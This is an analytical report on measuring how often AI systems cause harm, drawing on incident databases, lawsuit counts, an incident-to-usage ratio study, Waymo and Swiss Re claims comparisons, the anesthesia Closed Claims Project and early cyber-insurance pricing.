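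MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of harm and severity, and does not collect its own. MIT says the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. By its classification, people caused about half of the incidents on purpose, and the AI systems involved were most often used to make deepfake videos. Much of the list therefore resembles what Allianz calls AI-accelerated loss, where a criminal uses AI to do an old kind of damage.

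The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs its monitor to give policymakers evidence. Software gathers the cases from news articles, and the monitor uses a broader definition of an incident than the other lists. For those reasons, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues left it out when they assembled 499 generative AI incidents for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). They used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar list that people review by hand.

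### What the yearly counts measure

MIT's tracker lists 179 incidents for 2023, 307 for 2024 and 453 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites lower figures from Stanford's AI Index: 149, 233 and 362. In both series, the 2025 count is about two and a half times the 2023 count.

Such counts may differ partly because they were taken on different dates, and editors keep adding old cases. At least 47 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern events before 2026. At least 37 of those date from 2025, and a count of 2025 incidents taken in April would have missed them. One new entry concerns a wrongful arrest in 2021, after police in Maryland allegedly relied on a facial recognition match. Actuaries can use earlier years to estimate how many claims will arrive late, but only because late claims follow a regular pattern. Additions to an incident list don't, since the list can grow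 by 15 entries when an editor takes an interest in Kosovo.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm, because each incident adds one to the total however many people it affects. In the same batch, Incident 1585 records that Discord's automated moderation system wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. In Incident 1477, scammers sent the owners of a missing puppy in Florida an AI-generated image of it and demanded a vet's fee.

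Li and colleagues point to harms that are unlikely to become news because they have no single moment to report. The databases define an incident as an event, so a gradual loss of skill or of illustrators' income rarely appears in them. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* makes the same reservation about labor displacement. Companies also have little reason to publicize their own failures, and *The Watchtower Imperative* calls the published counts severe underestimates partly for that reason.

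The lists can overstate harm too. When a report did not establish whether anyone was hurt, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one entry, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong. That is defensible for mapping the kinds of harm AI can cause, but an insurer would want evidence, such as a vet's opinion, before paying a claim.

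It is unclear how much of this would ever reach an insurer. A team at Verisk judged that about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 potentially had some insurance impact, according to Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026). That is a much looser test than whether an insurer paid a claim. In Atherton's batch, 25 of the 148 entries are political or influence campaigns and 12 are synthetic sexual abuse, and many of the 27 scams took money from individuals who probably had no policy covering it. Allianz's short list of confirmed losses and Verisk's 77% could therefore both be accurate.

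### How many lawsuits there are

A March 2026 report by Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo counted more than 700 lawsuits related to generative AI in the United States from 2020 to 2025. Yearly filings rose 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). At those growth rates, about half of the suits were filed in 2025. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) cites an earlier Testudo figure of an 81% rise for January to April 2025, so filings seem to have sped up during the year. Testudo sells insurance against these suits, which gives it a reason to favor a high count.

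Other counts are much smaller. The Database of AI Litigation, which law students and a professor at George Washington University maintain, had 415 entries when researchers used it for a study discussed below. After removing four duplicates and keeping only cases that involved generative AI or similar systems, they had 217, of which 173 dated from 2023 to 2025. The database omits litigation over patents on AI technology, according to GW Law's *DAIL*, whereas patent suits make up 11.9% of Gallagher Re's total. But 11.9% of 700 is only about 83 suits, so most of the difference must have another cause, probably what each team accepted as "related to" generative AI.

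Copyright cases account for another 11.2% of the suits in Gallagher Re's report, and those labeled personal injury for 10.2%. That label is misleading because these cases are about privacy violations and the misuse of personal data. The three types together make up a third of the total.

The number of filings can also differ from the number of disputes. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, used the same lawyers and shared long identical passages, but filed separately. Private plaintiffs brought five more complaints against the company that week. A tally could show thirteen new lawsuits, or six if it merged the states' cases.

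Shareholder suits over "AI washing" also complicate the totals. Their number depends on how often executives talk up AI and how far share prices fall afterward, so a weak stock market could produce a wave of "AI lawsuits" in a year when the AI systems worked well.

### Who gets sued

Lawsuits and news reports both concentrate on the companies that build AI. TIME found that incident reports name the major AI companies most often and attributed this to their market dominance. A study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which Sellers reported in October 2026, found that deepfakes and copyright suits were the most prominent in AI's loss history, while deployers, the firms that use AI systems in their work, barely appeared.

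This is odd, because courts and regulators generally treat AI as a tool and hold the organization that deploys it responsible for its output, according to a Gallagher Re finding reported by Risk & Insurance. Developers' contracts also leave more of the loss with that organization by capping what a customer can recover.

Deployers may be missing from the lawsuit data partly because the big copyright suits are about how developers trained their models, which deployers had no part in. Suits against deployers may also be hard to identify as AI cases. A patient who sues a clinic over a bad diagnosis will allege negligence, and the complaint may never mention the software. The researchers who used the George Washington University data searched for words such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "deepfake", and a search like that will miss such a case. Small losses also tend to end in a refund or a quiet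 settlement. The absence of deployers is therefore weak evidence that they cause little harm, but it does suggest that few large, public disputes had reached them by 2026.

That could change. *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the consulting firm J.S. Held sees litigation moving away from how AI systems are built and toward how they behave in use. That shift needn't bring in separate deployers, though. The eight states' complaints are about how ChatGPT treats its users, and OpenAI is both its developer and its deployer.

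The AI cases in court opinions also differ from the AI incidents in the news. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared US federal court opinions with about 990 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI system failures and limitations made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the categories of opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15% of the incidents, while the closest category made up under 5% of the opinions. The opinions are a narrower sample than the filings, since a case that settles early may never produce an opinion.

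### The incident-to-usage ratio

None of these counts has a denominator. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout works at AIUC, the AI insurer, and the co-authors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and other insurers. They wanted something like road deaths per mile driven, but claimed only to compare how fast incidents and use had grown from 2023 to 2025, not to estimate the actual rate.

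They combined four series on incidents and five on usage.

| Series | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | | |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports involving generative or frontier AI | Depends on press attention |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Average of notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI's own moderation actions, and reports to the US center for missing and exploited children | Grows when OpenAI gets better at detection; only the reports to the center go back to 2023 |
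| Anthropic's disclosures | Average of banned accounts and reports to the same center | No 2023 figure for bans; zero reports in 2023 |
| Lawsuits | The 173 suits from the George Washington University database | Allegations, mostly American |
| **Usage** | | |
| Gemini | Monthly users | Ignores how much each person uses it |
| ChatGPT | Weekly users | The same |
| ChatGPT messages | Messages per day | Starts in 2024 |
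| Tokens | Units of text and other data that models process, across providers | Swollen by "reasoning" models and by AI in Google Search |
| Enterprise spending | What companies pay for access to AI models | Misses in-house models; ignores falling prices |

They then divided each series by its own 2023 value, so that every series starts at 1, and averaged the results into an incident index and a usage index. Enterprise spending counts twice, because the other four usage series mostly reflect consumers. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26. The ratio is

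3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by about 80% in two years.

Trout and colleagues had to use judgment with some of their inputs. In 2024, for example, OpenAI removed a feature that let search engines find shared chats and deleted the links in bulk. Those deletions made up more than 80% of its moderation actions that year. The researchers sensibly left them out because they reflected a policy change and would have dominated the series.

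### What happens when a series is dropped

To see whether any one source was responsible for the fall, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn (9 versions) and without each pair of series (36 versions). The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. With one series missing, it ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level.

The one exception in 45 occurs when both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits are removed, leaving only what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about themselves. The ratio then rises sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing 2023 data, which must explain much of it, because the incident index in this version reaches 145.8 times its starting value. But they go too far in concluding that no pair of sources drives the result, because the fall depends on including either press reports or lawsuits.

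The arithmetic also has a problem. Removing one series from a plain average of four can raise the result by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to about 5.0, but the appendix gives 5.94 for the index without the AI Incident Database. A plain average with spending counted twice could not exceed about 23, but the usage index without ChatGPT's weekly users is 33.58. The most likely reason is how the indexes treat series that have no 2023 value and join late, for which the appendix gives no formula. Reported incidents roughly doubled and lawsuits tripled while enterprise spending grew 25-fold, so the direction of the result probably doesn't depend on this treatment, but the 80% is harder to trust.

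Comparing one series of incidents with one series of usage shows a less dramatic change in the one case where both come from the same company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times from 2024 to 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times, so the number of actions and reports per message fell to 87.5% of its 2024 level. At that pace it would fall by about 23% in two years. Trout and colleagues suspect that better detection is hiding a larger improvement. That is possible, but it can't be confirmed from these data.

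### Why a falling ratio is not a falling harm rate

The number of reported incidents is the amount of AI use times the rate of harm per use times the share of harms that people report. Reported incidents per use can therefore fall because AI causes harm less often or because people report a smaller share of the harms.

In this invented example the harm rate stays the same.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
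| Uses | 1 million | 19 million |
| Harms, at 1 per 1,000 uses | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Share reported | 10% | 2% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 380 |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 100 | 20 |

Reported incidents grow 3.8 times and the ratio falls by 80%, as in the real indices, although AI causes exactly as much harm per use as before.

Reporting fell from 10% to 2% in two years, and some drop was likely because incidents become less newsworthy as they are repeated. The five-hundredth chatbot to invent a refund policy will not be an international story as the first was. The number of newspaper reporters also did not grow nineteenfold, and the incident database has only a small group of editors. Trout and colleagues recognize that growing public interest in AI brings more cases to light, but they suspect that underreporting heavily outweighs this effect. If so, underreporting makes their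 ratio fall too fast. Some cases are also added to the database late, which makes the newest year's count too low, though 37 extra cases would raise a count of several hundred by only about a tenth.

The mix of uses also matters, because someone who starts asking a chatbot for recipes adds to the usage index but has little chance of being harmed. If most of the growth came from such uses, the average harm per use would fall even if medical and legal questions stayed as risky as before. Another problem with the token count is that a model that "thinks" at length before answering can use many times more tokens for the same question.

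Other biases inflate the incident index and could make the true fall larger than the measured one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures include harms they prevented, for example by banning accounts in time, and OpenAI's notices may count one event several times. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incident index is the weaker of the two, since it mixes harms that happened, attempts that failed and allegations in court. They describe the exercise as directional, with three yearly data points, and do not claim statistical significance.

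AI probably became somewhat safer per use between 2023 and 2025, because reporting would have had to fall drastically to explain the whole decline in the ratio. How much safer is unknown. The ratio also gives every incident the same weight, and the same report argues that the worst cases are getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025, so an insurer could face fewer claims per customer and still lose more money.

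### Claims, lawsuits and news reports side by side

Lawsuits and news reports fill some gaps in insurers' records and have gaps of their own.

| | Insurance claims | Lawsuits | News reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure known? | Partly: the insurer knows its policies, but seldom how much AI each customer uses | No | No |
| Cost known? | Yes once the claim closes, between the retention and the limit | Sometimes: the demand is usually public, the settlement often not | Occasionally, as the victim or company tells it |
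| Cause known? | Seldom recorded as AI | Alleged in detail, but few cases reach a judgment | As the reporter understood it, and often disputed |
| Delay | Weeks to years | Often years after the harm | Days for a striking event; years if an editor finds it later |
| Who is left out? | Uninsured victims, excluded or small losses, harms that cost no money | People without a lawyer, a legal theory or a defendant they can find | Companies that keep quiet, slow harms, places the lists' editors don't follow |

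Lawsuits are most useful as evidence of the largest losses. Anthropic's public $1.5 billion copyright settlement is the biggest in history, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). News reports are better evidence of harm to victims who never sue, such as the many people whom anonymous scammers cheat with cloned voices.

The three sources overlap, so adding their counts together would count some cases more than once. A dispute over Eightfold's hiring software, which allegedly scored job applicants in secret, appears in both the AI Incident Database and the George Washington University lawsuit collection, and if Eightfold has reported it to an insurer, it is also a claim. Matching the records would require names, which insurers do not publish. Even matched records would lack exposure, meaning how much the AI systems were used. Exposure is much easier to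 measure for a car, which has an odometer, than for a chatbot.

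## Driverless cars and anesthesia: where claims records measured harm

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and knows how many miles they have driven. With Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, it has twice compared its liability claims per mile with those of human drivers. These two studies are probably the clearest measurement so far of how often an AI system causes harm. Anesthesiologists, the doctors who keep patients unconscious or free of pain during surgery, could not calculate a rate from claims, but they worked out what was hurting their patients by reading thousands of old malpractice files.

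### Waymo's claims per million miles

Both Waymo studies count liability claims for injuries or damage that the cars allegedly caused. Waymo (2024) treats these claims as a proxy for at-fault collisions. If another driver runs into the back of a Waymo at a red light, the claim normally goes against that driver and does not count. According to Insurance Journal (2023), Swiss Re and Waymo preferred claims to police reports because insurers hear about more crashes and record them more consistently.

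The first study covers 3.8 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel, according to Waymo (2023). Swiss Re compared these with its records on private cars from 2016 to 2021, which include more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles.

Drivers crash more often per mile in some places than in others, so Swiss Re didn't use a national average as its benchmark. It used claims from cars insured in the ZIP codes that Waymo served, weighted by Waymo's mileage. As an invented example, if human drivers had 5 claims per million miles in San Francisco and 2 in Phoenix, and Waymo drove 70% of its miles in San Francisco and the rest in Phoenix, the benchmark would be 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.1 claims per million miles.

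*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) summarizes claims data in which human drivers had 3.26 property damage claims per million miles and Waymo had 0.78. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had three such claims, and human drivers would have had about 12. Waymo had no injury claims. Human drivers had 1.11 per million miles, so they would have had about four over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had been as risky as human drivers, the chance of seeing no injury claims would have been *e*^(−4.2), or about 1.5%.

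The second study, from December 2024, covers 25.3 million miles and adds Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance.

Swiss Re also added a second human benchmark. Waymo's cars are new, while many private cars are old and lack modern safety equipment, so some of Waymo's advantage might come from the cars rather than the software. The second benchmark includes only recent models with driver assistance, such as automatic braking. Waymo's reductions were slightly smaller against this benchmark.

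| Miles and type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million, property damage | 3 | 12 | 76% | 29% to 95% |
| 3.8 million, injury | 0 | 4 | 100% | 12% to 100% |
| 25.3 million, property damage, all cars | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| 25.3 million, injury, all cars | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| 25.3 million, property damage, newer cars | 9 | about 64 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
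| 25.3 million, injury, newer cars | 2 | about 20 | 90% | 64% to 99% |

The intervals come from applying the Poisson method described earlier to Waymo's claim counts. This treats the human rates as exact, which is reasonable for chance error because those rates rest on hundreds of thousands of claims. The first study's results were consistent with a fairly modest safety gain, but in the second, even the low end of the widest interval had Waymo causing about 64% fewer injury claims than people driving newer cars.

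Waymo has driven much farther since then. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, puts the company's total at 170.7 million miles through December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. If the injury claim rate stayed the same, Waymo would have had about 13 claims by the end of 2025, compared with an expected 175, and the interval for the reduction in injury claims would narrow to about 87% to 96%.

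### Objections to the Waymo studies

Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, and both companies would gain if driverless cars looked safe. Outsiders cannot check the claims, because insurers keep them private. But the claims come from people Waymo's cars allegedly hit, so Waymo does not decide who files one. Public records also suggest that its cars crash less often. The 2026 pricing paper cites a comparison using police-reported crashes over 7.1 million Waymo miles, which found 55% fewer crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. The 55% reduction is much smaller than the 88% reduction in property damage claims. One likely reason is that police reports include crashes that other drivers cause, and even a perfect driver cannot avoid all of those.

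Swiss Re had to estimate how many miles human drivers covered, because private insurers do not read odometers regularly. *Initial Indications of Safety* rightly raises this as a weakness of the first study, but only a very large error would matter. If people in those areas drove 20% more than Swiss Re estimated, the expected 78 property damage claims would fall to 65 and Waymo's reduction would go from 88% to 86%. They would have to drive almost nine times as far as estimated to erase the difference.

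Some injury claims are filed long after the crash, and both of Waymo's were still open at the time of the second study. The human data were older and therefore more complete, which favored Waymo. If late claims doubled Waymo's total from two to four, the reduction would still be about 85%. Waymo would need another 24 injury claims to match human drivers.

Matching the roads is harder. Private cars registered in a San Francisco ZIP code also drive on freeways outside the city, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Waymo's taxis mostly stayed on city streets at the time, so the human benchmark was probably too low, which made Waymo look worse than it was. But Waymo also chose which areas to serve and can suspend service in a storm, which could make it look better. The published totals don't show by how much.

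Waymo's cameras could also reduce claims without making anyone safer. Someone with a weak or invented claim may drop it when they learn that the car recorded the crash. Human drivers rarely have such good evidence. This probably doesn't explain most of an 88% reduction, but it could explain some of it.

The studies provide little evidence about deaths, partly because an injury claim can be for anything from a sore neck to a fatality. US drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause about 0.3 deaths over 25.3 million miles. Even over 200 million miles, the expected number is about 2.5, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 8% chance of causing none. Claims data can therefore show that Waymo's cars cause fewer ordinary injuries long before anyone can show the same for deaths.

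### How insurers isolate one safety feature

Judging by the benchmark of newer cars, human drivers with driver assistance cause roughly a sixth fewer property damage claims and a fifth fewer injury claims per mile than drivers in general. That comparison can't show which feature helped, or whether people who buy new cars drive better. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit that US auto insurers fund, has spent years studying this problem.

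Insurers send HLDI their claims and the number of vehicle-years they insured. Each record has a vehicle identification number, which gives the make, model and model year. When a feature is optional, HLDI asks the manufacturer which cars have it. HLDI can then compare otherwise identical cars with and without a feature such as automatic braking.

The owners may still differ, so HLDI uses a statistical model that also accounts for the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, how many vehicles there are per square mile in the area, the deductible and the insurer's own view of the driver's risk. In simplified form, the model is

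log(expected claims) = log(vehicle-years) + *a* + *b* · *F* + terms for the driver, the place and the policy

where *F* is 1 for a car with the feature and 0 for one without. The number *b* is the effect of the feature with the other factors held equal. If *b* is −0.15, for example, the feature multiplies the claim rate by *e*^(−0.15), or 0.86, which means 14% fewer claims.

In 2012 HLDI reported a reduction of about this size in property damage liability claims for Acura and Mercedes cars with automatic braking. Lane departure warnings, which alert a driver who drifts across a line, showed no such benefit. This is evidence that the reduction was not simply the result of careful drivers buying expensive equipment, because they would presumably have had fewer claims with either feature.

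When a feature is standard, HLDI has to compare different models, because no identical car without it exists. In 2011 it found that Volvo's XC60, which came with automatic low-speed braking, had 27% fewer property damage liability claims and 51% fewer injury liability claims than other midsize luxury SUVs. Some of that difference may be due to differences between Volvo buyers and other drivers.

Manufacturers often sell several features together, in which case HLDI can only estimate the effect of the package. It also doesn't know whether drivers leave a feature switched on or how far they drive. An insurer comparing firms with and without a particular AI tool would face the same problems, since a firm may have bought the tool and barely used it.

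### How anesthesiologists read the files

In the early 1980s anesthesiologists were 3% of the doctors covered by US malpractice insurers but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, and their premiums soared. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, started several safety programs (Cheney 1999, *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*). One of these, which Cheney directed, collected closed claims, meaning claims that had been dropped, settled or decided in court.

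Severe anesthesia injuries are so rare that a hospital may go years without one, which makes them hard to study in the usual ways. Malpractice insurers had already gathered records of these injuries from many hospitals. A typical file contained the hospital and anesthesia records, staff statements, expert reviews, summaries of testimony and the cost of the settlement or verdict.

Practicing anesthesiologists volunteered to read the files at the insurers' offices. For each claim they filled in a standard form on the patient, the operation, the sequence of events, the injury, the quality of care and the payment. The project's investigators then checked the form. If they questioned the volunteer's judgment, a second investigator looked at the claim, and if disagreement remained, three investigators discussed it and decided. The project excluded claims for damage to teeth and any claim where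 the file did not make clear what had happened.

By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers, which covered about 14,500 of the country's 23,000 anesthesiologists. *Closed claims' analysis* (Metzner, Posner and colleagues, 2011) reported a total of 8,954 claims, but by then the participating insurers covered only about a third of anesthesiologists. The project still runs, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists moved it to its Anesthesia Quality Institute in 2019.

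Expert reviewers make errors too. Cheney reports acceptable agreement among the reviewers, but Metzner and colleagues list poor agreement on whether care was appropriate as a limitation. They also mention outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same care more harshly when the patient died. The reviewers' account of what happened is therefore probably more reliable than their judgment of whether the doctor was at fault.

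### From patterns to monitoring standards

In 14 of the first 900 claims, a healthy young patient having surgery under spinal anesthesia, which numbs the lower body, suffered a sudden cardiac arrest. The staff responded appropriately, yet six patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage. Any one hospital would probably have seen only a single case and attributed it to bad luck. The investigators suspected that chest compressions were not sending enough blood to the brain, because spinal anesthesia also blocks nerves that maintain blood pressure. They recommended giving epinephrine, a drug that raises heart rate and blood pressure, early.

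Breathing problems were a much larger group. Caplan, Posner and colleagues (1990), in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia*, found them in 522 of 1,541 claims, and 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. Inadequate ventilation, where the patient gets too little air, accounted for 196 cases. In another 94, the doctor put the breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe, and in 87 the doctor struggled to insert the tube. The reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the injuries.

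Two devices could give that warning. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, and it quickly shows when a tube is in the wrong place because the stomach produces almost none. The society's standards committee considered the claims findings when it wrote rules requiring pulse oximeters during surgery and in the recovery room, and a carbon dioxide check after a doctor inserts a breathing tube. Cheney says the claims were the only substantial evidence at the time that covered the whole country, but does not say they caused the rules. The findings on breathing tubes that were difficult to insert also led to guidelines for those cases in 1993.

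*Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) reports that death and brain damage made up 56% of anesthesia claims from the 1970s but 32% of those from the 1990s. Breathing problems fell from 36% of claims to 14%. Insurers paid on 64% of the claims from the 1970s and 45% of those from the 1990s.

The types of claims that declined make it more likely that the monitors helped. Among claims for death and brain damage, Cheney found fewer cases of inadequate ventilation and of tubes in the esophagus, which the monitors can detect. Difficult tube insertions, which a monitor doesn't make easier, stayed about as common as before, so they serve as a rough comparison group. In 2011, Metzner and colleagues reported that claims for tubes in the esophagus had nearly disappeared.

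### Why the files give no death rate

The fall from 56% to 32% is a change in the mix of claims, which can happen while the number of deaths stays the same. Suppose insurers had 100 claims in one decade, 56 of them for death or brain damage. If the next decade brought another 56 severe claims but 119 minor ones instead of 44, the severe share would be 56 / 175, or 32%.

Posner reports that outpatient surgery, where patients go home the same day, grew from almost no claims in the 1970s to 25% of all claims in the 1990s, and that most of these claims were for temporary injuries. Even if none of them had involved death or brain damage, those severe injuries would have made up 32 / 75, or about 43%, of the remaining claims. The growth of outpatient surgery could therefore explain at most 13 of the 24 percentage points by which the severe share fell, and at least 11 need another explanation.

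To calculate a rate, the project would have needed the number of anesthetics the insured doctors gave, but malpractice insurers cover doctors by the year and don't count their patients. An insurer can calculate claims per anesthesiologist. Ranum's *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* does this for The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, and finds no clear change from 2005 to 2013. But in this rate, a doctor who treats 1,500 patients a year counts the same as one who treats 500.

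Cheney describes how the project got around the lack of a count of anesthetics in claims records. The claims had shown doctors what to look for, but the files for children often did not show why the heart had stopped. In 1994 the project therefore helped set up a registry of cardiac arrests at hospitals that also counted their anesthetics. By 1999 the 63 participating institutions had reported nearly 300 cases in more than a million anesthetics, or 2.7 per 10,000.

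### The dispute over how far deaths fell

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, said in 2000 that anesthesia deaths had fallen from two per 10,000 anesthetics to one per 200,000 to 300,000, which would be a 40- to 60-fold drop. *Patient Safety It's in Our Heritage*, an article for anesthesiologists, repeats the figures and the Institute's reasons for the improvement, which were new technology, guidelines, simulation training, a safety foundation and strong leadership.

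Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed studies from 1966 to 2000 and argued that the two figures measured different things. The lowest published rate, about one in 200,000, counted only deaths caused solely by anesthesia in fairly healthy patients. Lagasse also studied two hospital networks in the 1990s, counting every death to which an anesthesia provider's error had contributed, and found about one in 13,000 anesthetics. That is less than half the old rate of two per 10,000, but the fall is much smaller than 40-fold.

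Cheney and colleagues took up the dispute in 2006 with an analysis of 6,894 claims from the claims project. They confirmed that the share of claims for death and brain damage had fallen from 1975 to 2000, but found that the fall seemed unrelated to the growing use of the two monitors. In *To See or Not to See*, an editorial on their paper, Lagasse (2006) said that nobody should have expected to find a link. Insurers had joined and left the project over the years, and lawyers had come to prefer young clients with lost wages to cases over the deaths of older patients. Both could change the mix of claims without any change in care.

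Lagasse also cited an earlier study that compared errors with legal action at one institution. Over three years, reviewers found 13 patients injured by an anesthesia provider's mistake, and none of them filed a claim. In the same period, 18 patients or families took legal action over care in which the reviewers found no mistake. With only 13 patients, the true share who file claims could be as high as about a fifth, but most such mistakes would still be missing from the claims files.

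Cheney had a partial reply in the price of insurance. Anesthesiologists' yearly premiums fell from about $30,000 in 1985 to $20,000 in 2005, which would be odd if they were injuring as many patients as before. Lagasse answered that insurers might have saved money by settling small cases instead of fighting them. That could explain some of the savings, but fewer severe injuries seem a simpler explanation for premiums falling by a third while most prices rose.

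Experiments have not settled the role of the monitors either. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomized trials in which pulse oximeters reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no significant effect on deaths. Deaths are so rare that none of the trials was large enough to detect a difference.

Anesthesia probably did become safer, and the monitors probably prevented the injuries they are designed to detect. The claims files support both conclusions but can't show how large the improvement was. Trout and colleagues, who hold up the project as a model for AI insurance, go further, crediting its best practices with helping to "drive a sharp reduction in fatalities". Cheney wrote more cautiously that researchers can use closed claims to form hypotheses but not to test them.

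### Could the same methods work for a chatbot?

The two cases had different strengths, and a few conditions did most of the work.

| Condition | Driverless cars | Anesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| Known exposure | Yes, in miles | No, only the number of doctors |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same places | None outside the files; a rough one inside them |
| Easily noticed harm | Yes, both sides see a crash | Yes for death and brain damage, less so for smaller injuries |
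| Near-universal insurance | Yes, almost every US state requires it | Yes, most doctors carry it |
| Expert review of causes | Not needed for the rate | Yes, by practicing anesthesiologists |

A chatbot that answers customers' questions for an airline or a shop has an exposure that is easy to measure, because the software can log every conversation. An insurer could ask for the yearly total, much as it asks for payroll in workers' compensation. But conversations differ in risk, just as a mile on an empty road differs from a mile in traffic. It would be better to count only those where the chatbot tells a customer about a price, a right or a deadline, and to leave out questions about things like opening hours.

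The company could also have a better comparison group than Waymo's. It can send customers at random to the chatbot or to human staff, so it doesn't have to match the two groups the way Waymo's comparison has to match roads and drivers. Suppose the chatbot gives a costly wrong answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and human staff do so in 2 of every 1,000. With 100,000 conversations each, the company would expect about 100 errors from the chatbot and 200 from the staff. The 95% intervals, 81 to 122 and 173 to 230, don't overlap. But someone would have to check all 200,000 conversations to find the errors.

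The errors would be harder to notice than a car crash. A customer wrongly told that she can't have a refund will often believe it. If she later learns that she was entitled to one, she may not remember where the wrong answer came from, and she may not think a $50 refund is worth a complaint.

Insurance coverage is the condition that chatbots most clearly fail to meet. Auto liability policies in the US usually have no deductible, so an insurer may hear about even a dented bumper. Business policies have retentions, often large ones, which the business pays before the insurer pays anything. If a business's chatbot has 10 million conversations a year and 1 in 1,000 costs a customer $50, customers lose $500,000 in total. But each loss is far below a $50,000 retention, so the insurer would record no claims unless the customers sued together.

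Expert review would be easier than it was in anesthesia in one respect, because the conversation log records what the chatbot told the customer. The reviewers would need to know the company's actual policy at the time and which version of the model gave the answer. They would also have to work faster. Posner puts the average time from an anesthesia injury to its entry in the database at five years, and few companies will still be using the same chatbot by then.

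A company would learn much more about everyday mistakes by sampling its own conversations than an insurer could from claims. Claims files would be more useful for rare, severe harms, such as a serious injury that results from a chatbot's advice. The files would still lack exposure data unless insurers asked for it. But a reviewer who read files from many companies could notice that several people had been hurt in the same way, as the anesthesiologists did with 14 cases out of 900.

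## What cyber loss data showed about rare, costly and changing losses

Driving and anesthesia change slowly enough that claims from a few years ago still largely reflect current practice. Cyber insurance, which companies have bought since the late 1990s, is a closer precedent for AI because the technology keeps changing, victims have reasons to keep quiet, and a few disasters make up much of the cost. Researchers have tried to measure cyber losses from public reports, breach notices, insurers' prices and claims files, and their estimates often differ.

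### What early insurers priced with

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, by Woods and Wolff, quotes Ty Sagalow, who helped create one of the first cyber policies at the insurer AIG. Sagalow's team had no claims to work from, so they compared a cyberattack to a fire and assumed that a customer could prove its lost income in the same way after either event. Then they asked some technology executives how often attacks might happen and how long recovery would take. Sagalow later called the answer "a complete guess". The policies were profitable, and around 2000 AIG reportedly had $100 million in sales and a loss ratio of 11%.

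A decade later, insurers were still guessing at prices. In filings with US regulators, they said they had based them on surveys, published breaches, competitors' prices, other kinds of insurance and their underwriters' experience. One reported no claims in three years. With few policies, that is weak evidence that the risk is low, as the earlier calculation showed. But cyber insurance remained profitable, and more insurers joined the market. In 2018 the median loss ratio for US cyber policies was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance.

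### Public loss records and the infinite mean

Advisen, a data company, collects cyber incidents from news reports, regulators and other public sources. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) uses only 3,792 of Advisen's 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, less than 3%, because the other records lacked a dollar loss or basic facts about the company.

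Among 719 malicious data breaches, the median loss was $530,000 and the average was $24.9 million, 47 times as much. A few very large losses made up much of the total, a pattern actuaries call a heavy tail.

Statisticians describe a heavy tail with a number called the tail index, written *τ*. For large losses, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is roughly

*P*(loss > *x*) = *C* · *x*^(−*τ*)

where *C* is a constant. The smaller *τ* is, the more slowly the chance shrinks as losses get bigger. If *τ* is 1 or less, the average of the distribution is infinite. Malavasi and colleagues estimated *τ* by comparing the largest losses with a threshold below them, and for most types of incident they got less than 0.5.

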